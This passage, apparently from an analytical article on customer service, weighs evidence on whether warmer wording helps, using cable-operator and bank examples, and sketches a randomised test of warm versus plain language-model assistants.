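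The results suggest that one assistant can do reasonably well on both compliance and expert-rated satisfaction. They are weaker evidence of warmth, because the paper gives no separate score for empathy, and the machine judge often disagreed with the experts about it. The bank could learn more from live cases by checking how many customers abandoned the chat, how many ended up with the wrong team and how many had to explain their loss twice.

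### Changing the words but not the service

Dixon and colleagues describe a cable operator that changed its wording more than its service. Customers disliked waiting at home for an eight-hour repair window the next day. When staff began offering a two-hour window three business days later as an alternative, the vast majority of customers gladly took the eight-hour one.

Customers got the same repair as before, so the way a company presents an unwelcome answer can affect how they take it. But the staff added a real choice, not a kinder tone, and the example has no figures or comparison group.

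A large bank in the same article stopped scoring its staff on whether they stuck to a script and began to assess skills such as negotiation and building rapport. The number of customers who paid their balances during the call rose by 5%, and commitments to a payment plan rose by 30%. Staff appeals against quality scores fell from between 20 and 30 a month to fewer than five.

The bank relaxed the procedure and encouraged more rapport at the same time, so either change could explain the better results. The figures also don't show whether staff still gave customers all the required information, and they would count a payment plan as a success even if the customer agreed to it without understanding it.

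A company could run a much cleaner experiment by randomly assigning each new customer to a warm or a plain version of its language-model assistant, with the same program checking the rules and deciding on refunds in both. Random assignment would include customers who rarely speak up as well as those who do, and using the same program would keep a change in policy from being mistaken for a change in tone. ChatGPT's warmth setting can't provide this comparison as long as users choose it themselves, because people who pick a friendly style may differ in many ways from those who pick an efficient one.

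The company would also need to measure more than satisfaction, since surveys miss errors that customers never notice. It would have to compare a random sample of decisions with the order records and return policy to find those errors. Counting repeat contacts and later purchases would show whether customers who gave good ratings had their problems solved and came back.
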